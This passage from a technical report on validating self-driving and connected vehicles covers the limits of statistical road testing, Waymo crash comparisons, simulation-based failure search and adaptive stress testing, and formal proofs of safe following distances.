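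The result depends entirely on failures being independent. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Engineers can reasonably assume that separate electronic boxes with separate power supplies break independently, but programming errors come from human reasoning, and different people find the same things difficult. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

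The programs in that experiment were fairly unreliable, failing on an average of 0.07% of inputs. More reliable programs might fail more independently, but testing cannot establish this. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours, with joint failures once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

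The same problem affects the two cars on the motorway, where the radar and the radio were each allowed to respond too late in one emergency out of 1,000. Confirming that rate for either one at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 emergencies without a late response. If hard braking happens once in 100 hours, that is 300,000 hours of driving. Confirming directly that both are late together in no more than one emergency in a million takes 3 million emergencies, or 300 million hours. Multiplying the two measured rates reduces the testing by a factor of 1,000, but it requires an argument that the late responses are independent. This argument is stronger for a radar and a radio than for three versions of one program, because they work on different physical principles, but it is weaker if both feed the same braking software.

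Butler and Finelli point out that experiments cannot show whether formal verification or voting between versions is better at such low failure rates, and they do not conclude that proof is better. The choice has to rest on extrapolation or on reasoning that no experiment can check.

### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a vehicle's safety before a road test. The previous model may have had a good record, or the programmers may have proved part of the software correct. Engineers can include such evidence by using Bayesian statistics. They state a prior belief about the failure rate, then revise it using the test results.

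Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini worked through the consequences in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In a simple version, the prior belief is worth b hours of failure-free driving. After a test of T further hours without failure, the probability of surviving the next t hours is:

(b + T) / (b + T + t)

With no prior evidence, b is zero, and a car that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion hours after the same test, the engineer needs a prior belief equivalent to 999,999,000 hours without failure, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on that belief.

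Testing is much better at removing doubts about frequent faults than about rare ones. In a hypothetical example, an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a braking program contains a fault that would cause a failure once in 10,000 hours. After 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, that chance falls to about half a percent. But if the suspected fault would cause a failure only once in 10 million hours, the same test leaves the chance at about 10%. A proof that rules out this rarer fault can reduce that chance far more than the test can, if the engineer has good reason to believe the proof describes the real program and car.

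An assessor can easily choose a prior that is too optimistic, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs, such as a level of confidence that the car meets its design goal, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with them. The paper applies this method to Kalra and Paddock's example, in which showing a 20% improvement takes 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected over that distance. If that many deaths occur, the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods under the priors assumed, so prior beliefs can lengthen a test as well as shorten it.

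### What driverless cars have recorded

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. The project has since become Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, and has now driven enough miles for some of these comparisons.

The most useful independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit organisation funded by US car insurers. Companies running driverless cars had to report even trivial contacts to the federal government, whereas human drivers don't report many of their crashes to anyone. To make the data comparable, the researchers read the written accounts of incidents from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, disregarding the car's expensive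 sensors and the company's fame.

Of 736 incidents involving several companies' cars, 159 met this criterion, including doubtful cases. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 of these incidents in just under 50 million miles. Teoh and colleagues compared these 64 with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways, where driverless Waymos did not yet operate.

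| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The mix of cities is not a plausible explanation either, because weighting the human rates by Waymo's own mileage, more than half of which was in Phoenix, still gives a reduction of 67%. The Austin figure means very little because it is based on only two crashes, and the true rate there could be anything from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

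Waymo's rear-end crash data are directly relevant to the two cars on the motorway, although they come from slower roads. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo cars ran into the back of another vehicle twice, compared with about 22 times expected at the human rate. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo cars 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, but the confidence interval just includes no difference.

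The study's main weakness is its subjective sorting of incidents, some of which were described in little detail. Counting the doubtful cases against Waymo helps to offset this. Waymo may also have driven on easier roads. Nearly half of its crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Nobody publishes the mileage at each speed limit, so the researchers could not correct for this difference. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent, but about half of its crashed cars were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues add that the results may not apply to other companies or future locations, and that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a car "safe".

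Waymo's own newer figures cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 95%. That works out to about three such crashes instead of an expected 58. Three is a small count, but if the human figure is right, the reduction is still at least 85% after allowing for chance.

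The injury figures for San Francisco show why that proviso matters. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at about 1.3. Waymo corrects for unreported injuries, which accounts for a factor of about 1.5. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues include Oakland and other surrounding areas. Both sources find that Waymo's injury rate is much lower than the human rate (by 90% and about 76%, respectively), but the exact percentage depends on the choice of baseline.

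### Can anyone compare deaths yet?

Road data cannot yet give a confident estimate of how often driverless cars are involved in fatal crashes. Waymo says it does not have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it does not report them separately from serious injuries. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in their data. Human drivers in their comparison were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national rate of 1.09 partly because it leaves out freeways and counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At a rate of 2.2, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have about one fatal crash on average, and would have none about a third of the time by chance.

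A comparison is more informative at 271 million miles, where the same human rate predicts about six fatal crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have less than a 2% chance of being in one or none. With two, the result would just miss the usual 95% confidence standard. If Waymo is as much safer than human drivers as its injury figures suggest, it is therefore close to the mileage at which a comparison becomes worthwhile. But the result would depend on one or two crashes and on a disputed human rate.

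### New software and new places

The formula for n assumes that p stays the same throughout the test, which is hard to defend for a car whose maker keeps changing the software. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) lists this first among the threats to conclusions drawn from mileage. Any change in the software or the surroundings may invalidate the experience from earlier driving.

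Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would leave too little data for each. If a release drives 5 million miles before it is replaced, Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have about one serious-injury crash over the same distance, so the absence of such a crash is almost no evidence about the release's serious-injury rate. Pooling is a reasonable way to measure the whole programme's effect on road safety so far, but it can't show that today's release is as good as last year's. About 80% of the miles in the IIHS study date from 2024, so the study mostly describes software that was at least 18 months old when the results came out.

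An update may also fail to fix a known problem. In 2025 Waymo recalled its software after cars drove past stopped school buses. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents came after the date Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. This does not prove that the fix made no difference, since the number of incidents also depends on how much the cars drove and how closely people watched them. Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions, so crash rates would not have shown the problem.

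The same caution applies to new places. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that Waymo operates in 11 US cities, while Teoh and colleagues cover four and Waymo's published comparison covers five. The crash comparisons also leave out freeways, and TechSpot reports that Waymo recalled almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Miles driven elsewhere are still evidence about a new city, since much of the driving is similar, but relying on them requires an argument that the differences do not matter.

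Le Lann is right that statistics do not reveal worst cases. After n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on the death rate is about 3/n per mile, which never reaches zero. The formula also assumes that each mile is an independent trial, but cars that share software or a radio channel can fail together. A fleet could have an excellent record until a faulty update or a jammed channel caused hundreds of crashes in one evening.

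### Is better than the average driver good enough?

A worst-case guarantee may be the wrong thing to ask for, since human drivers don't offer one. If a driverless car has far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, keeping it off the road until someone proves it safe leads to avoidable deaths. Waymo cites a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly better than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The Governors Highway Safety Association complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting human drivers' record.

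This is a strong argument where the data exist, as they now do for serious injuries on city streets. It also fits Le Lann's own definition of safety, which concerns rates of harm.

Koopman objects that safety involves more than the net rate. A car could save its passengers while putting more cyclists at risk, or it could drive negligently in ways that people would not forgive in a human. An average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is also a fairly low bar. Waymo's figures answer part of this objection. The IIHS study had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to support a conclusion, but Waymo now reports nine cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65. The school bus cases are closer to Koopman's concern, because a driver who passes a stopped school bus has done something wrong even if no child is there.

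Judging safety is harder before the data exist. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough using a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, rather than its crash record. It completes the safety case before the cars go out, then uses the crash record to check its decision. Kalra and Paddock likewise expected road testing to come too late, and recommended pilot studies and regulations that change as the evidence comes in.

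Designers of connected vehicles do not yet have a road record comparable to Waymo's. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and cameras, so their record is evidence for driving by on-board sensors. It does not show whether a car can safely follow 5 m behind another while relying on radio messages to brake in time. A platoon operator who wanted to use the "better than average" argument would first need hundreds of millions of miles in platoons, and some other reason to believe that the first of those miles were safe to drive.

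## Searching for failures in simulation

A platoon operator can crash simulated trucks as often as necessary without hurting anyone, and can simulate emergencies that might not occur in real traffic for years. Simulation is therefore an obvious way to look for failures before the first vehicles go on the road. How much the operator learns depends on which cases the engineers run and how closely the simulated vehicles and radios resemble real ones.

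### What a simulator computes

A driving simulator advances time in short steps of, for example, 50 ms. At each step it calculates what each car's sensors detect and which radio messages arrive, runs each car's control software on that information, and moves every vehicle according to its steering, acceleration and braking. The whole emergency involving the two cars on the motorway takes fewer than 100 steps.

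Each part of the calculation leaves something out. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Communication-Latency-Aware Co-Simulation Platform*, joined several programs to test a car that a remote computer controls over a 5G network:

- Vehicle motion comes from a detailed model of a BMW, with its mass, suspension, tyres and brakes. The researchers measured what they could, estimated the rest, and compared the result with test drives.
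- The sensor is "ideal", meaning that the software receives the true positions and speeds of nearby cars. It never overlooks a stationary lorry.
- Traffic follows densities and speeds that laser scanners recorded on a highway.
- Radio delays are random numbers from a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail, which the researchers fitted to measurements from Shanghai and a Hungarian proving ground.

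The radio model is the least convincing part for worst cases. The Hungarian data cover about 6,000 messages and provide little information about delays that occur less than once in 2,000 messages, so the curve's tail is largely a guess. In Shanghai the test car drove at 40 km/h or less, while the simulated car started at 90 to 130 km/h. The model includes late messages but not lost ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the delays had no consistent effect on collisions and concluded that delay does not directly cause collisions except in extreme situations. Fifteen runs for each combination of delay and traffic are weak evidence about rare, long delays.

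*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates radio reception from the distance between vehicles and the buildings in the way. With the default settings, a message that travels 100 m past the worst obstruction still has a 99.3% chance of arriving, after about 10 ms. The formula has no term for other radios transmitting at the same time, so heavy traffic does not make reception worse. The simulation includes delays and losses on a crowded channel, which are Le Lann's main worry, only if the tester adds them as a fault.

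### Why random runs miss the worst case

The simplest way to use a simulator is to draw the circumstances at random, run it many times and count the collisions. Suppose that the two cars collide in one simulated emergency out of a billion. The probability that a million independent runs all miss the collision is:

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.001) ≈ 99.9%

If a collision occurs in about one in a billion runs, a 95% chance of seeing at least one takes about 3 billion runs, by the same arithmetic as for road miles. At ten seconds per run, one computer would need about 950 years and 1,000 computers about a year. Measuring the collision rate to within 20% would take about 32 times as long.

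More computing power does not help if the model gives the dangerous case the wrong probability. If a simulator drops each message independently with a 10% chance, any ten consecutive messages have a one in 10 billion chance of all being lost. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the simulator could match the measured average loss rate and still almost never produce ten losses in a row.

### Making rare failures common

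Importance sampling makes dangerous circumstances artificially frequent, then corrects for this when counting. For example, if the front car sends three copies of its braking message and each has an independent 1% chance of being lost, the true probability of losing all three is one in a million.

The tester raises the loss probability to 50%, so that all three copies are lost in about one run out of eight. Each loss is now 50 times too common, so the tester gives it a weight of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. A run with three losses has a weight of 0.02³, or 8 in a million. In 8,000 runs the tester expects about 1,000 such failures, which gives:

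1,000 × 0.000008 / 8,000 = 0.000001

This is the correct answer, with a standard error of about 3%. Ordinary sampling would need about 1.1 billion runs for the same precision.

The method only speeds up the search for failures whose causes the tester has thought of. Suppose the rear car's computer also freezes in two emergencies out of a million, and the tester leaves that probability unchanged. The 8,000 runs will miss the freeze about 98% of the time. The tester will then report a failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is three in a million, and the small standard error will make the wrong number look reliable.

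### Steering towards a violation

Falsification is a search for any run that breaks a stated rule. The program scores how close each run came to breaking the rule, rather than recording only whether the rule held, and uses the score to choose the next case. For the rule that the two cars must not touch, the score can be the smallest gap between them during the run.

In the following example, both cars travel at 100 km/h, 14 m apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². A negative score means a collision.

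| Delay before the rear car brakes | Rear car's braking | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 8 m/s² | 8.4 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 5.7 m |
| 0.2 s | 7 m/s² | 1.6 m |
| 0.3 s | 7 m/s² | −1.2 m |

The scores show that weaker brakes and a longer delay each reduce the gap, so the obvious next test combines them, and this produces the collision. A tester who recorded only passes and failures would have seen three identical passes before that test.

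Real searches use standard optimisation methods and vary many more quantities. They can get stuck where every small change raises the score, even though a worse case lies further away. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) also point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that falsification looks for the lowest score, which may belong to a freak event. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve into your lane at the last moment, but a designer learns little from such a crash.

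### Finding the likeliest failures

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high reward. Here the program controls the surroundings, such as the wind or other drivers, and the reward has three parts:

- At each step, the program receives the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
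- If the run ends in a failure, it receives a bonus.
- If the run ends safely, it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which the vehicles missed each other.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely failing run scores highest. Suppose that the two cars collide only if the radar is late, with a probability of 0.001, and all three messages are lost. If the messages are lost separately, with a probability of 10% each, the total probability, including the late radar, is 1 in a million, and its logarithm is −13.8. If a single burst with a probability of 0.005 can destroy all three, the total is 5 in a million and the logarithm is −12.2. A successful search would therefore report the burst, which is also more useful for a designer to know about.

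Lee and colleagues tried this on prototypes of ACAS X, the successor to the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS. They could run the software but not inspect it, so the search controlled the simulator through the seeds of its random number generator. Replaying the same seeds returned the simulator to an earlier situation. The search favored sequences that had earned high rewards but also kept trying ones it had rarely tried.

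Researchers searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18 of them. In one, the system advised a pilot to climb, but the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the model allows for a pilot to respond, so the climb started from below the other aircraft. The researchers started from encounters that were likely to go wrong, so the 18% is not a failure rate for real flights. A variant of the method runs two simulators side by side and rewards cases in which one system fails and the other does not. A car maker could use this variant to look for faults that a software update has introduced.

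*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to cars. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning found likelier failures than the earlier search technique, and found them more efficiently. Corso, Du and colleagues reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) that the original method still tended to find crashes that no driver could avoid, and to repeat the same types. They built knowledge about driving into the search and found a larger and more varied set of failures.

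Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, combined this kind of learning with importance sampling. They based simulated drivers on records of normal driving and trained them to make dangerous manoeuvres at the moments when these mattered most. Most driving is uneventful and adds almost nothing to the training, so they removed the uneventful moments from the data and joined up the critical ones. They then reweighted the results to estimate the crash rate in normal traffic. They tested a real automated car in virtual traffic on highway and urban test tracks, and reported that the evaluation ran 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

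A factor of that size would cut Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles to between 2,750 and 275,000. But the estimate is only as accurate as the model of normal driving it relies on. If the records contain no driver who brakes as hard as possible on a motorway, reweighting can't recover how often that happens.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) used dense reinforcement learning to create test environments for connected vehicles. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites such work as evidence that learning can actively expose failures, but notes that rewards in reinforcement learning are often sparse. It uses risk fields to give the learner more frequent guidance on safety.

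In 2025, Zhao and colleagues used a simpler method, in which a simulated car braked suddenly or cut in when it came within a set distance of the test car. This raised the share of time the test car spent less than 50 m behind another vehicle from about 20% to 48%, and made collisions much more frequent. Because the researchers did not reweight the results, the simulated collision rate does not estimate the rate on a real highway.

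### What a result proves

One collision in simulation disproves the claim that the modelled car never collides, and other engineers can replay the run to check it. They still have to find out whether the real car would collide, because the simulated car in front may have braked harder than a real one can, or the simulator may have produced the collision in error. When Wu and colleagues left out the step that settles the vehicles into their lanes before a test, the simulator produced a spurious collision, which disappeared when they restored the step.

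A search that finds no failures does not prove that the car is safe. Lee and colleagues say they do not know whether a near collision was impossible in the 82 encounters where the search found none, or whether the search missed it. If a million random runs produce no failure, the failure rate in the model is below about 3 in a million, with 95% confidence. A directed search gives no such limit, because its cases are not a random sample.

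The exception is a search that covers every case. If ten messages can each arrive or be lost, there are 1,024 patterns, and a computer can run them all. If none leads to a collision, the runs prove that the model has no collisions with that fixed speed, gap and set of brakes. Twenty messages give more than a million patterns. Speeds and braking strengths vary continuously, so no list of runs can include every value. Exhaustive proof methods can cover whole ranges of values, but they are hard to apply to large and complex models.

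### Isolating the effect of a radio fault

A simulated car that crashes after losing a message might have crashed anyway. In October 2026, Wu and colleagues addressed this by simulating the same car twice in the same traffic. One copy acts on the radio messages it receives, with any faults they contain or suffer in transmission. The other runs the same software but receives the true positions and signals. The program attributes the failure to communication only if the first copy breaks the safety rule and the second does not. If both break it, the traffic situation was too dangerous even with correct information.

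The tester describes a situation in ordinary language, and a large language model (GPT-4o, released by OpenAI in 2024) turns the description into a structured test. Fixed rules then check that the fault is strong enough to matter. If a car receives a message every T seconds with a normal delay of L seconds, losing k messages in a row leaves it with information at least kT + L seconds old. The forward collision warning in the study treats information as too old after 0.3 seconds. With a message every 0.1 seconds and a delay of 0.01 seconds, two losses guarantee an age of only 0.21 seconds, while three guarantee 0.31, so the rules require at least three.

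Wu and colleagues first ran 112 scenes, of which 100 had normal traffic and a radio that worked normally. In 60 scenes, the car made at least one decision using wrong information, but the paired test attributed a safety failure to communication in only one of them. Flagging all 60 would therefore have produced 59 false alarms. None of the 100 normal scenes had a failure attributed to the radio, which is a useful check against false positives.

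They then wrote 50 tests with deliberate faults, and only 7 led to a failure caused by communication. For each of the other 43, the program tried up to 120 variations in details such as the timing of the fault and the speed of the cars. This search used falsification, scoring each run by how close it came to failing, and found a failure in 23 cases. Separately, the language model read the results and rewrote the test description, which produced a failure in 8 cases, 6 of them among the 23. Together, the two methods raised the number of tests that led to a failure from 7 to 32.

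In one rewritten test, a message wrongly kept showing a green traffic light. In the first version, the message froze after the car had decided to stop, so it did no harm. The language model moved the fault to cover the moment of decision, and the car drove into the junction on red while its twin stopped.

The program was designed to cause failures, so 32 failures out of 50 is not a failure rate for V2X. The search also ran on a simplified stand-in for the main simulator, and 17 of the 25 additional failures came from that search alone. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet established how well the search works in the full simulator.

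The types of fault that caused failures are probably more informative than the totals. Most missing or late messages did no harm, because the software detected that its information was old and switched to a safe fallback. Messages that looked current but had the wrong content were more dangerous. This suggests that a bound on message delay, which Le Lann puts first, addresses only part of the problem. But the tests mostly concerned warnings and decisions at junctions, where a car often has time to stop. In a platoon with 5 m gaps, a car may already be too close to brake safely by the time it detects that its information is out of date.

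Another experiment more closely resembled the case of the two cars on the motorway. The first of three vehicles braked hard. The third could not see it or receive its radio signal directly, but the middle vehicle could pass on the warning.

| Middle vehicle | Third vehicle starts braking after | Smallest gap | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relays the warning | 1.49 s | 22.7 m | 0 of 10 |
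| Has a radio but does not relay | 3.52 s | 0.1 m | 7 of 10 |
| Has no radio | 4.21 s | not given | 9 of 10 |

The relay clearly helps in this scenario. However, ten runs without a collision would still be consistent with a collision rate of up to about 26%, at 95% confidence, and the runs all use the same emergency. European beacons could not provide this benefit, because ETSI does not allow receivers to forward them.

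The paired test does not settle Le Lann's claim that V2X can make a car less safe than it would be with only its own sensors, because the twin has perfect information, which no real car has. To test the claim, Wu and colleagues would need a third copy of the car with realistic sensors and no radio.

### Checking the simulator itself

Le Lann wants simulated models "proven to match real objects", and accepts either a demonstration or sufficient evidence. That is a reasonable demand, and much of the older research on wireless networks would not meet it. In *MANET Simulation Studies* (2005), Kurkowski, Camp and Colagrosso audited six years of papers from a leading conference on mobile ad hoc networks, in which moving radios communicate without fixed infrastructure. Of 151 papers, 114 used simulation. The audit found:

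- 34 of the 114 did not name the simulator, and none said whether its code was available.
- Of the 58 that used a publicly available simulator, 7 gave its version.
- Of the 109 that simulated network protocols, 39 stated how many runs they had done.
- Of the 112 with graphs of results, 14 showed confidence intervals.

Kurkowski and colleagues concluded that fewer than 15% of the papers were repeatable and that only about 12% appeared to use sound statistics. Some mistakes were easy to make. The most popular simulator used the random seed 12345 by default, so a researcher who forgot to change it could run the simulator 100 times and get the same result each time. The auditors also found that one of their own protocols behaved differently after they upgraded their compiler.

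The audit is more than 20 years old and did not concern vehicles specifically. It also measured what researchers reported, and a badly documented simulation may still be correct. But nobody else can check such a simulation, which is a serious problem when lives depend on the evidence.

Repeatability is also not enough, since a simulator can give the same wrong answer every time. Newport, Kotz and colleagues (2007) noted in *Experimental Evaluation of Wireless Simulation Assumptions* that all simulations of wireless networks have to simplify how radio waves travel, and that these simplifications may strongly affect how the network software behaves. They asked how much realism is enough, and the answer depends on the claim being tested. A model that predicts average delays well may be useless for predicting how many messages a burst destroys.

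Engineers usually validate a simulator by performing the same manoeuvre in reality and in simulation and comparing the measurements, as Zhao and colleagues did for their model of the BMW. For the two cars, an engineer could brake real vehicles from 100 km/h on wet and dry roads and check whether the simulator predicts the gap. For the radio, the engineer could record messages among many transmitting vehicles and compare the longest runs of losses as well as the average. Each comparison supports the simulator only under conditions close to those tested.

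Regulators have begun to require this kind of evidence. The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, allow manufacturers to use simulation if they assess the credibility of the simulation tools and validate them for the intended use. This is close to what Le Lann asks for, although the rules accept evidence of adequate accuracy instead of a mathematical proof that the model matches the car.

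### Using proof, simulation and road tests together

An engineer can also use each kind of evidence to look for mistakes in the others. Schwammberger, Harper and colleagues call this corroborative verification and validation in *Integrating Formal Verification and Simulation-based Assertion Checking in a Corroborative V&V Process* (2022). A proof usually concerns one property at a time and rests on assumptions it cannot check. Simulation can help with both limitations.

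One proposal is to turn traffic rules into automatic checks on a simulated drive. Under the British Highway Code, for example, drivers should not join a road until there is a large enough gap. Engineers might prove separately that a car obeys this rule and that it gives way to pedestrians. Checking both rules in the same simulation may reveal a situation in which they conflict.

They also suggest running simulations at the limits of a proof's assumptions. If a proof for the two cars assumes that the radio never loses more than two messages in a row, the engineer would simulate two losses in a row, then three. The first run checks that the simulator is consistent with the proof. The second shows whether the car stops closer than planned or crashes as soon as the assumption fails. A brake test on a track could then check the stopping distances used in both the proof and the simulation.

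Schwammberger and colleagues prefer to say that two methods agree only when someone has made a real attempt to refute one with the other and failed, not merely when nobody has found a contradiction. They take this standard from the philosopher Karl Popper. It matters because a proof and a simulator may share a mistake. If both use the same wrong figure for the rear car's brakes, they will agree in every run, and only a test with the real brakes can reveal the error. The 2022 paper proposes the method but does not try it out, and it leaves the integration of physical tests to future work.

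## Proving that a vehicle can stop in time with its own sensors

Following another car in a lane is one of the few parts of driving where engineers can prove safety instead of searching for failures. The physics involves only school algebra, and a computer can check the proof. The proof can cover every speed, every pattern of braking and trips of any length, but it holds only if the car's brakes and sensors are as good as the engineers assumed.

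### The safe following distance

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from a speed v travels v² / (2b) before it stops. From 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car braking at 4 m/s² stops in 112.5 m, and one braking at 9 m/s² stops in 50 m.

Suppose that the front car brakes to a standstill. The rear car travels some distance before its brakes act, and then needs its own braking distance. It stops in time if the gap at the start is larger than:

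reaction distance + rear car's braking distance − front car's braking distance

The two cars on the motorway needed only 14 m because they braked equally hard, so their braking distances cancelled out. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, allow for unequal brakes. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is a set of driving rules that they developed at the self-driving technology company Mobileye. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe gap is:

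d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

- v₁ and v₂ are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most the rear car may accelerate during that time, since it may be speeding up when the front car brakes.
- b is the weakest braking that the rear car will apply afterwards.
- B is the hardest braking that the front car may apply.

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

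Take both cars at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 9 m/s² for the front car. The rear car travels 15.25 m during the response time and reaches 31 m/s. It then needs 31² / 8 = 120.1 m to stop, while the front car stops in 50 m:

15.25 + 120.1 − 50 ≈ 85 m

If the rear car knows that the front car cannot brake harder than 4 m/s², the front car's stopping distance rises to 112.5 m:

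15.25 + 120.1 − 112.5 ≈ 23 m

So 62.5 m of the original gap is needed only because the front car might have much better brakes. Halving the response time would shorten the gap by just 11.5 m. If cars are 4.5 m long and travel at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,200 cars an hour at the original gap and about 3,900 when the gap is 62.5 m shorter.

A radar cannot measure how hard the car ahead is able to brake. That car could report it by radio, but the rear car would then have to rely on the report. If the rear car kept a 23 m gap and the front car braked at 9 m/s², harder than it had reported, the two would collide about 2.5 seconds later, with the rear car going 56 km/h faster than the front car.

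Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derive the formula for a front car that may brake harder than the rear car, so that the gap is smallest either at the start or after both have stopped. If the rear car instead brakes at 9 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a required gap of zero, but the cars come closest while they are still moving, and the rear car needs about 1.7 m. A designer who put reported brake limits straight into the formula could overlook this condition and set too small a gap.

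### From one emergency to a whole trip

The formula covers a single emergency. During a trip the rear car makes thousands of decisions, and each must leave it able to avoid a collision whatever the front car does next.

In RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. The rear car may then carry on for the response time, accelerating at no more than a. After that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the situation is dangerous. The proof is by induction. A collision cannot happen while the gap is safe. Whenever the gap becomes dangerous, the required response gets the car back to a safe gap or to a standstill without a collision. The same argument applies to each later dangerous situation.

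Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did this proof by hand. For a computer to check such a proof, someone has to write the cars, their controllers and the laws of motion in a formal logic. In 2011, Loos, Platzer and Nistor, in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, did so with a hybrid model, which combines continuous motion with discrete decisions. Their model for two cars repeats these steps any number of times:

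1. The front car picks any acceleration between its hardest braking, B, and its greatest acceleration, A.
2. The rear car may always brake, at a rate between b and B. If it has stopped, it may stay where it is. It may choose any other acceleration only if the gap passes a test.
3. Both cars move according to the laws of motion for any time up to ε (epsilon), the longest the rear car can take to react.

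The test in step 2 is that the gap must be larger than:

v₁² / 2b + (A / b + 1)(½Aε² + εv₁) − v₂² / 2B

Multiplying out the brackets turns this into the RSS formula, with A in place of a and ε in place of ρ, so it also gives 85 m for the cars at 30 m/s.

The proof depends on an invariant, a property that is true at the start, remains true after every step and rules out a collision. Here, it is that the rear car is behind the front car and would still stop behind it if both braked immediately, with the rear car decelerating at b and the front car at B. If both are travelling at 30 m/s, the rear car needs 112.5 m to stop and the front car needs 50 m, so the gap must be more than 62.5 m.

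The next table follows the cars through the worst half second, in which the front car brakes at 9 m/s².

| Gap at the start | What the rear car does for 0.5 s | Gap afterwards | Gap the invariant then requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | accelerates at 2 m/s² | 88.6 m | 84.0 m |
| 80 m | accelerates at 2 m/s² (forbidden) | 78.6 m | 84.0 m |
| 80 m | brakes at 4 m/s² | 79.4 m | 61.9 m |

A car with a gap of 90 m passes the test, and the invariant still holds after it accelerates. With a gap of 80 m it fails, and if it accelerated anyway, it would no longer be guaranteed to stop in time. If it brakes instead, its margin over the invariant is 17.5 m both before and after, even though the front car brakes hard. Loos and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera to check the same reasoning with symbols instead of numbers, which covers all speeds, gaps and braking limits.

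They then extended the result to any number of cars and lanes. In some models of a line of cars, each car reacts a little late to the one ahead, and these delays add up to a crash. The proof rules this out if every car obeys the two-car rule. They modeled a lane change as a car disappearing from one lane and appearing in another, which is allowed only if it leaves safe gaps in front and behind. The proof is modular, so an engineer who changes the cruise controller only has to redo the two-car part.

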